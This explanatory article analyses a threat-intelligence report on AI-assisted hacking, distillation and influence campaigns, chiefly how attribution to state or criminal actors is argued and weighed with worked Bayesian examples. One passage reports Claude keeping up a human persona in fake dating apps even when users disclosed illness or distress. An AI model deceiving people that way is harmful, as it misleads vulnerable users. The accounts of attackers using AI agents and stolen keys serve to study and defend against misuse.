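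China's commerce ministry replied to the agencies, calling the accusations groundless and a pretext for an industrial monopoly (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*). It added that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This second argument defends the practice itself, so it would apply even if the accusations were factually correct. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, also objected that the agencies had published no evidence.

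### The claimed match with Midnight Blizzard

Anthropic describes another actor, GTG-20006, as Russian espionage. Its evidence is of three kinds:

- **Language:** one operator is a Russian speaker who uses the handle "JackPoterz".
- **Targets:** the group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.
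- **Methods:** Anthropic considers the group's way of working consistent with that of Russian state espionage.

Language is weak evidence, since the same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who extorted hotel-booking and finance companies. The group's targets are stronger evidence. It stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, which someone who only wanted a ransom would have little reason to do. But it also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body, which criminals could sell.

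Anthropic then writes that its attribution is "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", which is Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. This means that Anthropic's findings agree with a link that others have published, not that Anthropic established the link independently. The same evidence can also fit other explanations. For example, a Russian-speaking operator could belong to Midnight Blizzard, another Russian agency or a criminal gang.

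Others state the claim more firmly when they repeat it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the actor's behaviour as "matching behaviors linked to Midnight Blizzard". Anthropic's own case study calls the operator's methods and targets "consistent with" state espionage, but its introduction to the cyber cases refers simply to "a state espionage operator".

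### Why sophistication no longer identifies an actor

Investigators used to treat a large, technically advanced campaign as a sign that a state was behind it, because few others could pay for the skilled people it required. Anthropic argues that this inference is no longer reliable. AI agents now do much of the scanning, tool-building, intrusion and sorting of stolen data, and anyone can download an attack framework that coordinates them.

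Its best example is a single French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, who targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The whole month-long campaign ran on stolen keys, so the activist paid for none of the model use. The students' group in Hunan found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month.

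Likelihood ratios with invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a state is behind a campaign. If 80 percent of state campaigns but only 10 percent of others used to be sophisticated, sophistication favoured a state by 8 to 1 and raised the probability to 73 percent. If the shares are now 90 and 60 percent, sophistication favours a state by only 1.5 to 1 and raises the probability to 33 percent.

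Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report, so they show that small groups can run such campaigns but not how often they do. Anthropic is also the source of the estimate that the campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. But the general point is consistent with the study of 832 banned accounts, in which the number of techniques an account used was a poor indicator of its risk.

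Some signs of an operator's skill may remain even when an agent writes good attack code, because the agent doesn't necessarily make the operator more careful. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran a large automated system for collecting credentials but exposed his own server's address and several passwords.

Anthropic concludes that criminals and state groups now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. Investigators have to infer intent, mostly from the choice of targets, which an impostor can copy.

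### A worked comparison with a false flag

A false flag is an operation designed to look like someone else's. Pareschi (2026) points out in *Analytic Abduction* that an adversary who anticipates the analysis can shape the evidence to mislead the analyst. The adversary can therefore exploit an analyst who settles on one explanation early.

Suppose an investigator considers three explanations for a campaign: a known Russian state group, criminals, or an impostor imitating the state group. The table gives invented starting probabilities, followed by the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if each explanation were true.

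| | State group | Criminals | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Prompts in Russian | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Defence ministries as targets | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Malware like the group's published samples | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| **Probability after these three** | **71%** | **under 1%** | **28%** |

The investigator multiplies the numbers in each column, then divides each product by the sum of the three products. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation.

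The evidence favours the state group over criminals by 2 × 14 × 10 = 280 to 1. An investigator who never considered an impostor would be 99 percent sure of the state group. Between the state group and the impostor, the likelihood ratio is 0.67 × 1 × 0.625 ≈ 0.42, so the same evidence slightly favours the impostor. An impostor wants investigators to notice the language and malware that a real state group may try to hide or vary.

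Evidence that an impostor would find hard to copy is more useful. Suppose the campaign used a server that the state group had used before and that nobody had mentioned publicly. If the chance of this is 0.3 for the state group, 0.01 for criminals and 0.02 for an impostor, the probability that the state group is responsible rises to 97 percent. Such evidence is useful only while the server stays secret, so investigators have a reason not to publish their best evidence. If they withhold it, readers have to take the attribution on trust.

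Pareschi recommends keeping rival explanations open until one passes a threshold, and setting that threshold by what is at stake. A provider that had ruled out stolen keys could already ban the accounts at 71 percent, because all three explanations involve a malicious user. A public accusation against a government should require a much higher threshold.

### Confidence terms and outside checks

Anthropic uses several terms for its confidence, which differ in strength.

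| Term | Claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with" | The published link between GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard | Whether the evidence fits another group equally well |
| "Suspected" | The criminals are ShinyHunters affiliates | How strong the suspicion is |
| "Likely" | The GTG-10007 operators live in Changsha | How far the probability is above one half |
| "High confidence" | Particular Chinese developers ran the distillation campaigns | What the confidence rests on |

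Anthropic gives no probabilities for these terms, so readers may understand them differently. A confidence term applies only to the exact claim it accompanies. For example, the US agencies wrote that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government ordered it.

Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. It accuses developers who compete with it, recommends buying AI access only through authorised channels, and credits the safeguards on its Fable model with defeating one of the distillation attempts. But it also includes unflattering material. In a network of fake dating apps, Claude stayed in character as a human in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled, even in some where users disclosed serious illness or distress. Including this makes the report look less like an advertisement, but it doesn't show that the attributions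 are right.

Outsiders still can't examine the sessions, but they have more information than they did after GTG-1002, when Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. The September report names the malware GTG-20006 used and lists internet addresses for several other cases. Defenders can search their own logs for these details, and a match would confirm an intrusion but not who was responsible.

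Anthropic's attribution of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic has better outside support. Anthropic found the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and the project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved.

Work by other companies supports Anthropic's descriptions of methods more than its attributions. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on CaptiveCrunch, Microsoft's name for the technique GTG-20006 used to reach hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. Anthropic doesn't say whom Microsoft held responsible. It also mentions that OpenAI has been warning of distillation since early 2025 and that Google published a tracker of distillation attacks in 2026. The warnings and the tracker make it more plausible that distillation campaigns exist, but they don't show whether Alibaba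 ran this one.

A direct test would require two companies to compare logs of the same campaign. Anthropic describes a case where this might be possible. It says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, collected answers to hacking exercises from a rival US company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them. The rival's logs should then contain the answers that Claude graded, at matching times. If the rival also attributed those requests to Zhipu, using evidence that Anthropic had not supplied, outsiders would have a much better reason to believe the attribution.
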